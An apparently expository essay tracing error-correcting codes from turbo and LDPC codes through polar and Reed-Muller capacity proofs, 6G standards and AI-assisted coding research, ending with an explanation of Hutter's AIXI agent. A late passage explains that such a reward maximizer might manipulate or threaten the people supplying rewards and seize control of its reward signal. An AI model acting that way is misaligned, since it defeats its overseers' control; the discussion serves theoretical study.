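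Costello and Forney report that, in general, shuffling N bits reduces the number of codewords close to any given one by a factor of about N. The shuffle would not have this effect without feedback in the encoders, because a single 1 remains a single 1 after any shuffle, and both encoders would output a short pattern. Together, the shuffle and the feedback make the code somewhat like Shannon's random codebooks, but two small circuits and a list of positions describe it completely.

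### Two decoders that share evidence

The shuffle makes optimal decoding of the whole code impractical, since bits that are neighbors for one encoder are far apart for the other. But each convolutional code is easy to decode separately because it has only 16 states. The receiver therefore uses one decoder for each code, and the two exchange results. The ordinary Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely message but does not estimate how reliable each bit is, so Berrou and his coauthors adapted a 1974 algorithm that calculates the probability of each bit.

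Suppose the channel reading gives odds of 2 to 1 that a bit is a 1. The first decoder also uses the nearby bits and its own check bits, and arrives at odds of 6 to 1. The second decoder already has the channel reading, so the first divides out that factor of 2 and passes on only the new evidence, 3 to 1. The second decoder starts from 2 × 3 = 6 to 1 and uses its own check bits to reach 30 to 1. It divides out the 6 and sends back 5 to 1, and the first decoder starts the next round at 2 × 5 = 10 to 1.

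As in Gallager's decoder, dividing out the old evidence keeps either decoder from counting it twice. The shuffle also helps, because the two decoders get their evidence about a bit from different neighbors. After many rounds the evidence becomes dependent anyway, and Costello and Forney note that further rounds eventually bring no improvement.

The two decoders together do not always find the most likely message. The coding theorist Robert McEliece told Science News in 2005 that coding theory before 1993 had focused too much on optimal decoding, and that the inventors' genius was to settle for "a good-enough decision".

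### How close the first turbo code came

Berrou and colleagues tested the code by simulation, with blocks of 65,536 message bits and 18 rounds of decoding. The bit error rate was below 10⁻⁵ when the ratio of energy per message bit to noise density was 0.7 dB. Shannon's limit for a rate-1/2 code on the Gaussian channel is 0 dB, but it rises to about 0.2 dB if the transmitter sends only two signal values, as theirs did. The code was therefore about 0.5 dB from the limit for such transmitters. The simulation covered about 8.4 million bits, so an error rate of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to only about 84 wrong bits.

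At the same error rate, the NASA standard needed about 1.6 dB more than the turbo code, even though it had a lower code rate. Galileo's system used nearly as little energy per bit as the turbo code and met a stricter error target, but it had a lower code rate, and its inner code had 16,384 states, compared with 16 for each of the turbo code's component codes. The cutoff rate corresponds to about 2.5 dB for a binary code of rate 1/2, and the turbo code worked with about a third less power.

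Costello and Forney put the decoding complexity at about the same as the NASA standard's, which is at best a rough comparison. With 18 rounds, two decoders and 16 states, the receiver does 576 state updates per bit, compared with 64 for NASA's Viterbi decoder, although NASA's system also had to decode a Reed-Solomon code. Later turbo decoders typically used four to ten rounds. With either number of rounds, the amount of computation was modest and grew only in proportion to the length of the message.

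### How outsiders found it

Berrou was a professor of circuit design, and Glavieux worked on digital communications at the same school. In the late 1980s, Gérard Battail in France and Joachim Hagenauer and Peter Hoeher in Germany had modified the Viterbi algorithm to report how reliable each of its decisions was. Glavieux suggested that Berrou try to build such a decoder on a chip. *Turbocodes*, by Berrou, Douillard and colleagues, says that the search for a suitable circuit took two years and that the invention did not come from any "linear and limpid theory".

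While working on the circuit, Berrou was struck by Hagenauer's remark that a decoder with soft inputs and outputs is a kind of amplifier for the signal-to-noise ratio. Electronics engineers routinely feed part of an amplifier's output back to its input. Berrou put two Viterbi decoders in series and tried to add feedback, which he told Abiteboul and Froidevaux was difficult for someone who "was not a coding expert". Turbo codes are named after turbocharged engines, which use their own exhaust to force more air into the cylinders.

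Much of the design in the 1993 paper came from trial and error. The inventors tried several feedback patterns and kept the one that worked best. Encoders with more memory, which would normally be stronger, did worse because repeated decoding failed to improve their results. Encoders with eight states needed 0.9 dB instead of 0.7 dB. The decoder assumed that the exchanged evidence followed a bell curve, but the inventors' measurements showed that it did not in the first round. Errors sometimes increased from one round to the next, so the inventors scaled down the evidence with a formula that included the constant 0.15, for which they gave no derivation.

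Guizzo (2004), in *Closing In on the Perfect Code*, reports that after the first simulations in 1991, Berrou asked himself every day whether the program contained errors. Burr adds that the year before the Geneva meeting, referees for the same conference series rejected a paper with similar results because it seemed too good to be true.

In Geneva, many people thought the inventors must have made a 3 dB error, meaning they were off by a factor of two somewhere. Muriel Médard of MIT told MIT News that people "almost laughed them out of the room", especially because they came from electronics. Many experts skipped the talk, but Guizzo describes a crowded room of young doctoral students and a few coding veterans, with people standing by the door. Several laboratories confirmed the results within a year. They could do so quickly because anyone with a computer could simulate the code and count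 the errors.

Shannon's theory influenced this work indirectly. Battail had long argued that codes should resemble random ones, an idea that goes back to the 1948 proof, and Costello and Forney say his work inspired Berrou and Glavieux. Theory also did some harm, because many specialists had concluded from the cutoff rate that nothing like this was possible. McEliece thought the inventors succeeded partly because they "didn't know the problem was supposed to be hard".

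Other people were close to the same discovery. At the same conference, John Lodge and colleagues presented a paper that also included the idea of passing on only new evidence. Collins and Paaske had already proposed feeding information back in NASA's concatenated codes. So someone else would probably have found turbo codes, or something similar, within a few years.

The design also did not need to be very precise. In 1998 Dariush Divsalar, McEliece and colleagues proposed a code that repeats each message bit several times, shuffles the copies and transmits their running sum. It came within about 1.5 dB of the Shannon limit, closer than any code known before 1993. Costello and Forney conclude that there seem to be many ways to get close to the limit by connecting simple codes with large shuffles. Shannon had proved that almost any long code is good, and many codes with practical decoders now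 appeared to be good too.

### The return of Gallager's codes

Soon after the Geneva conference, several researchers independently arrived at codes like Gallager's. One was David MacKay, the Cambridge physicist who later wrote the textbook with the disk-drive example. He and Radford Neal had invented a family of codes based on very sparse tables of equations. MacKay (1999) recounts in *Good Error-Correcting Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices* that they generalized it and then realized they had rediscovered Gallager's work.

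MacKay proved that Gallager's codes can get arbitrarily close to capacity under optimal decoding if the number of equations per bit is allowed to grow. His proof covers a broad class of channels, including some where errors come in bursts. He had only experimental results for the practical decoder, with which the codes came almost as close to the limit as turbo codes. He wrote that "it is indeed easy to think of good codes," in answer to the old complaint that all codes are good except those we can find.

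Daniel Spielman, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted faster encoding and decoding, so he built codes from expander graphs, in which every small set of bits is connected to many different equations. The work of encoding and decoding these codes grows only in proportion to the block length. In 1995 Niclas Wiberg showed in his doctoral thesis at Linköping that turbo codes and LDPC codes are both codes on sparse graphs, and that their decoders are versions of one general algorithm. Late in his thesis work, he discovered that Michael Tanner had published many of the same results in 1981.

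These rediscoveries suggest that by the mid-1990s the ideas were fairly easy to find for people coming from physics, computer science or the study of graphs. They found the codes without Gallager's publications, though his theory saved them some work afterwards. Because turbo codes were getting attention, the rediscovered codes also found an audience quickly, unlike Tanner's paper.

### Predicting when the decoder will succeed

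Gallager had calculated how his decoder would behave without loops, but he had not proved that the calculation described real codes, which do have loops. In *The Capacity of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes Under Message-Passing Decoding*, Richardson and Urbanke (2001) supplied much of the missing proof and extended the calculation to many kinds of channel. The method, called density evolution, tracks the average reliability of the decoder's estimates from round to round. It is simplest on the erasure channel, where each bit is either known or missing.

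A code in which each bit appears in three equations and each equation contains six bits has a rate of 1/2. A channel that erases each bit with probability e has a capacity of 1 − e, so no code with this rate can be reliable when e is above 0.5.

Let x be the probability that a bit is still missing when the decoder passes its value to one of its equations. An equation can fill in a bit only if it knows the other five, which has probability (1 − x)⁵. It therefore fails with probability 1 − (1 − x)⁵. The decoder leaves out whatever came from the equation it is passing the value to, so the bit is still missing in the next round only if the channel erased it and both of its other equations fail. The new probability is

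x′ = e(1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

Initially, x equals e. With e = 0.4, Richardson and Urbanke's *Modern Coding Theory* (2007) gives the values for the next five rounds as 0.34, 0.306, 0.2818, 0.2617 and 0.2438. Progress is slow at first but speeds up as the equations have fewer missing bits. After 12 rounds x is about 0.09, and after 17 it is about one in a million.

With e = 0.45, x falls to about 0.355 and stays there, so nearly a third of the block is never recovered. The threshold, the highest value of e at which x still falls to zero, is about 0.429 for this code. A channel that erases 42.9 percent of its bits has a capacity of 0.571, and the code's rate is about 88 percent of that.

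The calculation ignores loops, but in a block of 1,000 bits, evidence can repeat as early as the third round. For a fixed number of rounds, though, the chance that a given bit has a loop within that many steps shrinks toward zero as blocks get longer. Richardson and Urbanke also proved that almost every long code performs close to the average. Below the threshold, a long enough random code will therefore almost certainly reach any desired bit error rate, while beyond it the error rate stays above some fixed value.

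On the Gaussian channel the calculation follows the same steps, but the computer has to track the whole distribution of reliabilities, from nearly certain to useless, instead of a single probability. This distribution is the "density" in the method's name.

Thresholds also show that a code can do better than another under optimal decoding but worse with message passing. One example puts each bit in four equations and eight bits in each equation, which keeps the rate at 1/2. Its message-passing threshold is 0.383, compared with 0.429 for the original codes, because an equation with eight bits is more likely to have a second bit missing.

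### Irregular codes

Gallager's codes are regular, meaning that every bit appears in the same number of equations. Michael Luby and colleagues found that codes work better when this number varies. Putting a bit in many equations gives it more chances of being filled in, but equations work best when they contain few bits. The designer of a regular code has to choose one compromise between the two for the whole code.

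Suppose half of the bits appear in two equations and half in four, with six bits in each equation as before. The average is still three equations per bit, so the rate is unchanged. A third of all the connections between bits and equations now belong to the bits with two equations, and two thirds to the bits with four. If y = 1 − (1 − x)⁵ is the chance that an equation fails, the formula becomes

x′ = e(y/3 + 2y³/3).

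The threshold rises from 0.429 to about 0.453. The decoder first recovers the bits that appear in four equations, which leaves fewer missing bits in the other equations and helps it recover the rest. Amin Shokrollahi, one of the researchers who developed irregular codes, called this a "ripple effect". Costello and Forney cite a rate-1/2 code with more carefully chosen numbers that can correct up to 49.55 percent erasures, where the limit is 50 percent.

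The same approach worked on the Gaussian channel. In *Design of Capacity-Approaching Irregular Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, Richardson, Shokrollahi and Urbanke (2001) used a computer to search for the mix of bits and equations with the best threshold. The best mix they found had a threshold within 0.06 dB of the limit for binary codes. In simulations, a code of this kind with a block length of one million came within 0.13 dB of that limit, closer than any turbo code known at the time.

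In *On the design of low-density parity-check codes*, Chung, Forney and colleagues then found a mix with a threshold within 0.0045 dB of the limit, which means it needs about 0.1 percent more power than the minimum. Each of its bits appears in between two and 8,000 equations. In simulation, a somewhat simpler code with blocks of ten million bits came within 0.04 dB of the limit at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁶. The simulated figure is the better guide to what an engineer could build, because the threshold is calculated for infinitely long blocks.

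Costello and Forney find it rather surprising that this required no change to Gallager's codes other than irregularity. McEliece likewise said that irregularity was the only important concept missing from Gallager's paper. The omission was significant, though, because without irregularity the codes performed only nearly as well as turbo codes.

Theory contributed more directly here than it had to turbo codes. A designer could calculate the threshold of a proposed mix without building or simulating a code, so a computer could compare many mixes. Density evolution could guide this search because it describes a decoder that people can run, whereas Shannon's theorem could not because it describes what is possible with an ideal decoder.

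### What the new codes gave up

The Reed-Solomon decoder for Voyager's data could correct any 16 wrong bytes in a block. Turbo and LDPC decoders came with no comparable guarantee. Density evolution describes average performance in very long blocks, so it does not show that a particular code with 1,000-bit blocks will work. But LDPC decoding failures are usually detectable, as Gallager had found. In 2001, the erasure channel was the only channel for which Richardson and colleagues could cite a proof that message passing reaches capacity.

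Turbo codes also have poor minimum distances. In the example with two surviving pairs, flipping both bits of a pair changes only those two message bits and eight check bits, about half of which the sender drops. The two codewords then differ in about six of 131,072 positions. If the noise is strong in those positions, even an optimal decoder will choose the wrong codeword. More careful shuffles avoid the worst pairs, but the minimum distance can grow only logarithmically with the length of the shuffle.

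This has little effect until other errors have become rare. As the signal power increases, the error rate of a turbo code falls steeply to somewhat below 10⁻⁵ and then levels off, at what is called an error floor. The simulation in the 1993 paper covered 8.4 million bits, too few to show much of this. In that many bits, an error rate of 10⁻⁶ would produce about eight errors, and a rate of 10⁻⁸ would usually produce none. A disk drive that needs an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ could not use a code with a floor at either level.

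Richardson and Urbanke describe the same division for LDPC codes. Failures that affect a large part of the block become exponentially rarer as blocks get longer, while failures from small weak spots in the graph decrease only as a power of the length. Almost all codes with the same mix have nearly the same rate of large failures, but their weak spots can differ widely. Designers therefore choose a mix with a good threshold first, then look for a code with that mix and few weak spots. This is only an analogy, but an approximate alignment method could similarly behave very well in typical cases and still have rare failures that ordinary tests are too short to reveal.

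LDPC codes can also require a lot of computation to encode. The equations are sparse, but the table that turns message bits into check bits usually is not. For a rate-1/2 code with a block length of one million, the table has 250 billion entries, so designers needed shortcuts.

Finally, long blocks take time to fill. A telephone call at 10,000 bits per second would take more than six seconds to fill the original turbo code's block of 65,536 message bits, and the receiver would then have to decode the block over several rounds. Practical systems could use shorter blocks, which performed less well, but the delay still mattered. Guizzo reported in 2004 that third-generation phones in Japan used turbo codes for pictures, video and mail, but kept convolutional codes for voice.

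## 2001 to 2026: Proofs and standards follow the working codes

By 2001 the best codes came within a few hundredths of a decibel of the Shannon limit, but message passing had been proved to reach capacity only on the erasure channel. Forney's concatenated codes had been proved to reach capacity on a broader range of channels, but the work of decoding them grows exponentially as the gap to capacity shrinks. In 2008, several years after phones began using turbo codes, Erdal Arıkan of Bilkent University introduced polar codes, the first with both a proof for a broad range of channels and a manageable decoder.

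### Polar codes

Arıkan (2008), in *Channel polarization*, combined several uses of a channel so that some message bits become easier to recover and others harder. Suppose the channel erases each transmitted bit with probability 0.5. To send two bits, u₁ and u₂, the sender transmits u₁ + u₂ and then u₂, where again 1 + 1 = 0. The receiver first works out u₁, which requires both transmitted bits, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. It then works out u₂, assuming for now that it has u₁ right. Either transmitted bit is now enough, because subtracting u₁ from the first one leaves u₂. The receiver fails only if the channel erases both, which has probability 0.25.

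The sender has in effect turned two equal channels into a worse one and a better one. The average erasure probability is still 0.5, so the total capacity is unchanged. The sender can then combine two of the worse channels in the same way, and two of the better ones. Each step turns a pair of channels with erasure probability e into one with 2e − e² and one with e².

| Channel uses | Erasure probabilities |
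|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.9375, 0.5625, 0.4375, 0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.996, 0.879, 0.809, 0.316, 0.684, 0.191, 0.121, 0.004 |

With 16 uses, four of the channels have erasure probabilities above 0.95 and four have probabilities below 0.05. As the doubling continues, nearly all channels become almost useless or almost perfect, and the share of almost perfect ones approaches the capacity, which is one half here. The sender puts message bits on the good channels and a fixed value, such as 0, on the rest. The erasure probabilities of the four best channels add up to about 0.06, so if a 16-bit block carries message bits on only those four, decoding fails at most 6 percent of the time. Longer blocks allow higher rates and fewer failures.

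Arıkan proved that this works at any rate below capacity on every two-input channel whose noise affects 0s and 1s alike. Encoding or decoding a block of N bits takes on the order of N log N steps, or about 20 million for a million-bit block. Guruswami and Xia later proved that, unlike in Forney's method, the block length and the work grow only as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the gap between the rate and capacity.

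Arıkan found the first efficient codes with a general proof by following up on exceptions to the cutoff rate, the limit for sequential decoding. He had known since his doctoral work in the 1980s that Massey and Pinsker had found ways around this limit, and he was trying to raise it. On an erasure channel with erasure probability e, the cutoff rate is 1 − log₂(1 + e), or about 0.415 at e = 0.5. After one combining step, the average over the two new channels is about 0.435, and after two steps it is about 0.448. Arıkan planned to give each channel its own outer convolutional code and sequential decoder, at a rate matched to the channel's quality. But when nearly every channel is almost perfect or almost useless, the right rates are close to 1 or 0, which means sending bits with no further coding or sending none. The outer codes were therefore unnecessary, which Arıkan called a "pleasant surprise".

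### Spatially coupled codes

A polar code has to be designed for its channel, because the positions that are good for one kind of noise may be bad for another. In *Spatially Coupled Ensembles Universally Achieve Capacity under Belief Propagation* (2012), Kudekar, Richardson and Urbanke proved that a modified form of Gallager's codes avoids this problem.

When each bit appears in three equations and each equation contains six bits, message passing works until the channel erases about 42.9 percent of the bits. An optimal decoder could continue to about 48.8 percent. The designer can close this gap by linking many copies of the code in a chain, so that each equation includes bits from neighboring copies. The equations at the ends of the chain have fewer unknown bits, so the decoder can solve them first. The recovered bits make the equations in the next copy easier to solve, and the solution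 spreads from both ends toward the middle. Message passing then works up to essentially the same 48.8 percent as optimal decoding. Making the ends easier to decode lowers the rate slightly, but the loss becomes negligible in a long chain.

Coupling also changes which codes are best. Without it, the code with four equations per bit and eight bits per equation does worse under message passing, even though an optimal decoder could handle about 49.8 percent erasures. With coupling, message passing gets close to that figure, so a designer can approach capacity by adding equations per bit, without the computer search for a good mix that irregular codes needed. A single coupled design also works near capacity on the whole class of channels that Arıkan's theorem covers, if the receiver knows which channel it has.

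Felström and Zigangirov had introduced codes of this kind in the 1990s, and other researchers had already calculated that the codes' thresholds were unusually high. Kudekar and colleagues presented their contribution as an explanation of why the codes perform so well.

### The proof for Reed-Muller codes

Polar codes also revived interest in the Reed-Muller codes of 1954. The two families use the same combining steps and differ only in which positions carry the message. A polar code uses the positions with the lowest failure probabilities, while a Reed-Muller code uses those that affect the most transmitted bits. For blocks of 32 bits at rate 1/2, with half the bits erased, the two codes share 15 of their 16 message positions. The remaining position has an erasure probability of 0.40 in the polar code and 0.60 in the Reed-Muller code. However, the Reed-Muller code has a minimum distance of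 8, compared with 4 for the polar code.

Abbe and Sandon (2023) write in *A proof that Reed-Muller codes achieve Shannon capacity on symmetric channels* that coding theorists may have suspected since the late 1960s that Reed-Muller codes reach capacity. In 2006 Costello and Forney thought that rate-1/2 Reed-Muller codes probably approach the Shannon limit with optimal decoding, but they knew of no proof. Most theorists had long since turned to codes with larger minimum distances.

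*Reed-Muller Codes Achieve Capacity on Erasure Channels* (Kudekar, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) gave the first full proof for codes of constant rate, though only for erasures. The proof uses almost no property of the codes except their symmetry. For any two positions in the block and any other two, some rearrangement of the positions moves the first pair to the second and leaves the set of codewords unchanged. Let h(e) be the probability that the receiver cannot work out a given bit from the others when the channel erases each bit with probability e. It rises from 0 at e = 0 to 1 at e = 1, and by the area theorem, the area under its curve equals the code's rate R. The symmetry makes the rise abrupt in long blocks. A curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at a point e* has an area of 1 − e* under it, so e* = 1 − R, which is the highest erasure probability at which any code of rate R can work. The same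 argument covers a class of BCH codes.

Channels that flip bits were harder. In 2021 Galen Reeves and Henry Pfister of Duke University proved that the bit error probability of Reed-Muller codes goes to zero at any constant rate below capacity. Pfister said in Duke's *Information Theorists Settle 70-Year-Old Communications Question* that people had long thought the codes would probably reach capacity but "nobody had any good idea" how to prove it. Their bound on the error falls in proportion to log log n divided by the square root of log n, where n is the block length. Going from blocks of a thousand bits to blocks of a million lowers the bound by less than a tenth, which is too slow a decline to prove that a whole block ever arrives intact.

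Abbe and Sandon closed this gap. They started with an estimate of each bit that is only somewhat better than a coin flip. They then took many sections of the block that share a small core but otherwise do not overlap, like the petals of a sunflower. Each section is a codeword of a shorter Reed-Muller code and gives its own estimate of the shared bits, so combining these estimates produces a much better one. Repeating the process makes bit errors so rare that a final argument can show the entire codeword is recoverable.

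All of these results assume optimal decoding, so they do not show how to decode a long Reed-Muller code near capacity. *A Short Proof of Coding Theorems for Reed-Muller Codes* (Ma, 2025) gives a shorter argument, but it also assumes optimal decoding, along with random shuffling like that in Gallager's codes. Theorists now have a short description of Reed-Muller codes and a proof, but still no fast decoder with the same guarantee.

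### What phones and networks use

Standards bodies adopted the new codes without waiting for these proofs. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (Rowshan, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes how third-generation (3G) networks adopted turbo codes for data and kept convolutional codes for short control messages. The turbo encoders had eight states instead of the 16 in the 1993 paper, and a block held at most 5,114 message bits instead of 65,536. Fourth-generation (4G) networks kept both families, with improvements. Wi-Fi and digital television standards adopted LDPC codes, and 5G replaced turbo codes with LDPC codes for data. Rowshan and colleagues list the advantages as very low error floors, less decoding work and delay, and support for speeds of several gigabits per second.

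When engineers adopted turbo codes for 3G, no one had proved that turbo decoding reaches capacity, but the engineers could measure how often it failed. If alignment research developed in the same order, usable methods would appear before proofs about them, and people would have to decide from tests alone whether to rely on those methods.

Polar codes are the one case in which a capacity proof clearly came before adoption. In 5G they protect control messages, which are typically short, and they work best for messages of up to about 250 bits. Arıkan's proof is about very long blocks, so it was not direct evidence that the codes would do well for short messages. For messages of fewer than 12 bits, 5G still uses older codes, including Reed-Muller codes.

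6G will change little in channel coding. In March 2026, *Towards a Unified Coding Scheme for 6G* described the drawbacks of 5G's two code families, LDPC and polar codes, and compared refined versions of each as a single replacement for both. In June, the standards body 3GPP agreed to reuse most of 5G's channel coding, according to Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions*. Ericsson expects the first commercial 6G systems in 2030. There is little left to gain on a single link. In *Has The Physical Layer Matured?*, Shafi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured 5G cells with strong signals and found them close to the capacity bound after allowing for overheads such as control data. They expect the largest further gains from using more antennas.

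### Short blocks

Polar codes needed two additions before they were competitive at practical lengths. Arıkan's decoder decides each bit once, in order, and a wrong decision can cause errors in later ones. In short blocks, many positions are still neither good nor bad, so wrong decisions are common. Sarkis, Giard and colleagues note in *Fast List Decoders for Polar Codes* (2015) that polar codes with the plain decoder do worse than LDPC codes at short and moderate lengths.

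The decoder in Tal and Vardy's *List Decoding of Polar Codes* (2012) keeps up to L candidate messages instead of one. At each message bit, it extends every candidate with both a 0 and a 1, then discards all but the best L. Even a moderate L brings it close to optimal decoding, with about L times the work of keeping one candidate. But polar codes still performed worse than the best LDPC codes, because the polar code itself was too weak. Tal and Vardy noticed that when the decoder chose the wrong message, the right one was usually on the list. The sender can therefore include a few check bits calculated from the message, and the receiver can discard candidates that do not match them.

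The check bits also make the code stronger. For a polar code with 1,024 message bits in a block of 2,048, *An Adaptive Successive Cancellation List Decoder for Polar Codes* (2012) reports that 16 check bits usually raise the minimum distance from 16 to 32. With those check bits and a list of 32, the code outperformed a somewhat longer LDPC code from the WiMAX wireless standard, according to *LLR-based Successive Cancellation List Decoding of Polar Codes* (2014). Minimum distance had been a poor guide to capacity in long blocks, but it mattered for this code.

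Better decoding cannot remove the basic disadvantage of short blocks, which is that the noise varies too much from one block to the next. If the channel erases half the bits at random, about 50 bits of a 100-bit block arrive, with a standard deviation of 5. No code can reliably recover more message bits than arrive, so a failure rate of one block in a thousand allows at most about 35 message bits. That is a rate of 0.35 on a channel with a capacity of 0.5. For blocks of 10,000 bits, the limit is about 0.485. With any code, halving the gap to capacity requires blocks at least four times as long. Calculations cited by Kudekar and colleagues suggest that polar codes with the plain decoder need blocks about 16 times as long.

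### Codes and proofs found with AI

Much of the AI-assisted work of 2025 and 2026 concerns problems for which the limits, or the best codes, were still unknown. One is finding the capacity of the deletion channel, which removes bits without leaving a gap, so the receiver can't tell which positions are missing. No exact formula for this capacity is known. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted research in information theory, describes how Papailiopoulos found upper and lower bounds that determine it to within a hundredth of a bit. AI agents using Claude and GPT-6 Astra Pro developed the proof and audited one another's work. Papailiopoulos wrote that he did not fully understand the proof.

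In another case, an AI system produced a better proof than the researchers had. Before writing *List Recovery for Random Low-Rate Linear Codes* (2026), its human authors proved a weaker version of the result. They then gave the question, but not their approach, to a system from UCLA that made many queries to ChatGPT 5.5 Sol. They checked the system's proof by hand. ChatGPT 5.5 Sol had failed to prove the theorem when they asked it directly.

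AI has also helped theorists prove more about Reed-Solomon codes. A decoder that may output a short list of codewords can handle more errors than half the minimum distance. For a long code of rate 1/2, a classical bound guarantees short lists up to about 29.3 percent errors. A user of the crowdsourcing site better.codes published a proof there that, for one code with 262,144 symbols, the lists stay short up to about ten errors beyond this bound. *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (2026) develops the idea into a general method, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. "Capacity" here is the limit for list decoding when errors can fall anywhere, not Shannon's limit for random noise.

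Other projects use AI to search for codes. *Machine learning discovers new champion codes* (2025) looks for codes that match or beat the best known minimum distance. Liu and Marquardt (2026), in *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution*, had a language model rewrite programs that construct codes for quantum computers, and improved on published codes in some ranges. When they optimized directly for the error rate in a simulated circuit, instead of a score based on minimum distance, the resulting codes usually had fewer errors but often a smaller minimum distance.

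*Coding Agents for Coding Theory* (Yeung, 2026) describes a five-week project that used a coding agent to find sets of words in a four-letter alphabet, such as DNA barcodes, that remain distinguishable after a few insertions, deletions or substitutions. The agent improved 13 records, including the one for words of length six, which rose from 114 words to 120. The first search stopped at 116 and recorded that the last type of symmetry it tried gave at most 112. A second session repeated the search with a better method and found the set of 120. The project checked only final answers, so it could not catch a wrong conclusion that a line of search was exhausted. An earlier mistake of this kind had delayed the work by three weeks. Coding theorists had made a similar mistake when they failed to recheck their early judgment of Gallager's codes.

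## 2000 to 2026: Uncomputable ideal agents and attempts to approximate them

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, compares every possible program with everything it has observed, just as the ideal decoder of 1948 compares every codeword with the received block. AIXI combines ordinary decision theory with a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

### Predicting with every program

Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol of a sequence by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every program whose output matches the sequence so far. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), which is the probability of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit.

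Suppose the data so far are 1111 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints 1s forever, and the other is 15 bits long and prints four 1s followed by 0s. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the method assigns a 97 percent probability to the next symbol being a 1. If the next symbol is a 0, the shorter program no longer fits. In the full method, infinitely many programs fit the data.

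In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) derives a limit on the method's total prediction error. Let pₜ be the probability that the method gives to the symbol that comes at step t, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the whole sequence. The sum of (1 − pₜ)² over all steps is at most ½ K ln 2, which is about 347 if K is 1,000. Each time the method gives the correct symbol less than a 50 percent chance, the sum grows by more than 1/4, so in this example that can happen at most 1,386 times, however long the sequence runs. A similar bound holds for random sequences with computable probabilities.

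A program's length depends on the programming language. But a program written in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, so changing the language adds at most the translator's length to K. A 100-bit translator would raise the limit of 1,386 by about 139.

### AIXI, term by term

A predictor only watches, while an agent affects what it will see next. At each step AIXI outputs an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. It treats its environment as an unknown program q that takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the whole agent in one line. In slightly simpler notation, if n is the last step in the plan, the action at step t is

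aₜ = argmax{aₜ} Σ{oₜrₜ} … max{aₙ} Σ{oₙrₙ} (rₜ + … + rₙ) Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The braces show what each operation ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q)) adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₙ with the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₙrₙ. The early part of this sequence is the agent's real history, so programs that contradict the history contribute nothing.
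- (rₜ + … + rₙ) is the total reward from now until step n in one possible future.
- Σ{oₙrₙ} averages over what the agent might receive at step n, and max{aₙ} picks the best final action given everything before it.
- The dots repeat these two operations for each earlier step, back to the present, where argmax{aₜ} picks the action with the highest average total.

For example, suppose an agent has two buttons and has only ever pressed the left one, which always gives a reward of 1. Two programs fit this history, a 10-bit program in which the right button gives 0 and a 12-bit program in which it gives 3. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so the right button's expected reward is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and AIXI presses the left button if only one step is left. With three steps left, it presses the right button. If that gives 3, AIXI can press it twice more for a total of 9, and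 if it gives 0, AIXI can go back to the left button for a total of 2. The expected total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4, compared with 3 for always pressing left. AIXI therefore explores when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up by exploring, without any separate rule for exploration.

### Where the uncomputability enters

Brute force is enough to compute the alternating sums and maximums. With two actions and two possible responses, each step multiplies the number of possible futures by four, so a 20-step plan has about a trillion.

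The uncomputable part is the sum over q. A program belongs in the sum only if it gives the right output, and Turing showed that no general method can identify the programs that run forever without producing output. A computer could run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight when the right output appears. The total would approach the true value, but nobody could tell how close it was, because a short program with a large weight might still be running.

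Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, studied how far AIXI is from being computable. They call a quantity limit-computable if some program can keep revising its answer and get as close as desired to the correct one, even if we can't tell when it is close. They argue that an ideal agent should meet at least this standard, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. Solomonoff's predictions meet it, but AIXI as Hutter defined it for an unlimited future does not. One reason is that two actions can have exactly the same value, so the one with the higher estimate may keep changing. Another is that the original definition takes into account only futures in which the environment never stops responding. Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable agent by changing that part of the definition and letting the agent choose any action whose value is within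 a small margin ε of the best.

### An ideal of capability

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. But that limit is on how much reward an agent can expect to collect, whatever the reward stands for, so even a perfect version of AIXI would not solve alignment.

Hutter recognized that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who provide it, and that AIXI might also take direct control of the reward signal. He expected AIXI not to take control of the signal, because doing so would be unlikely to help it survive in the long run, just as most people avoid hard drugs. But people who avoid drugs usually care about other things too, while AIXI values survival only as a way to get more reward. If it could seize the signal and keep control of it, no other plan would earn more reward.

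AIXI can also misjudge harm to its own hardware. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. Each "max" in the formula assumes that the agent will still be able to choose the best action at that later step. If a robot were considering a repair that would leave its sensors working but corrupt its decisions, the formula would value the repair as if all later decisions were still perfect. The agent cannot rely on experience to correct this, because some mistakes are final. Hutter's example is a robot that works well until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good, before it can learn about recharging.

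These failures do not depend on AIXI being uncomputable. Because AIXI has an exact formula, we can identify which assumption causes each one. Researchers later tried to specify aligned behavior with similar precision.

### A brute-force version and a small practical one

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t computing steps per action. These programs are candidate agents rather than environments. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect, and AIXItl runs them all and takes the action with the highest estimate. Because a worthless program could be chosen if it overestimated its reward, AIXItl first checks every possible mathematical proof up to a chosen length and keeps only programs proven never to overestimate.

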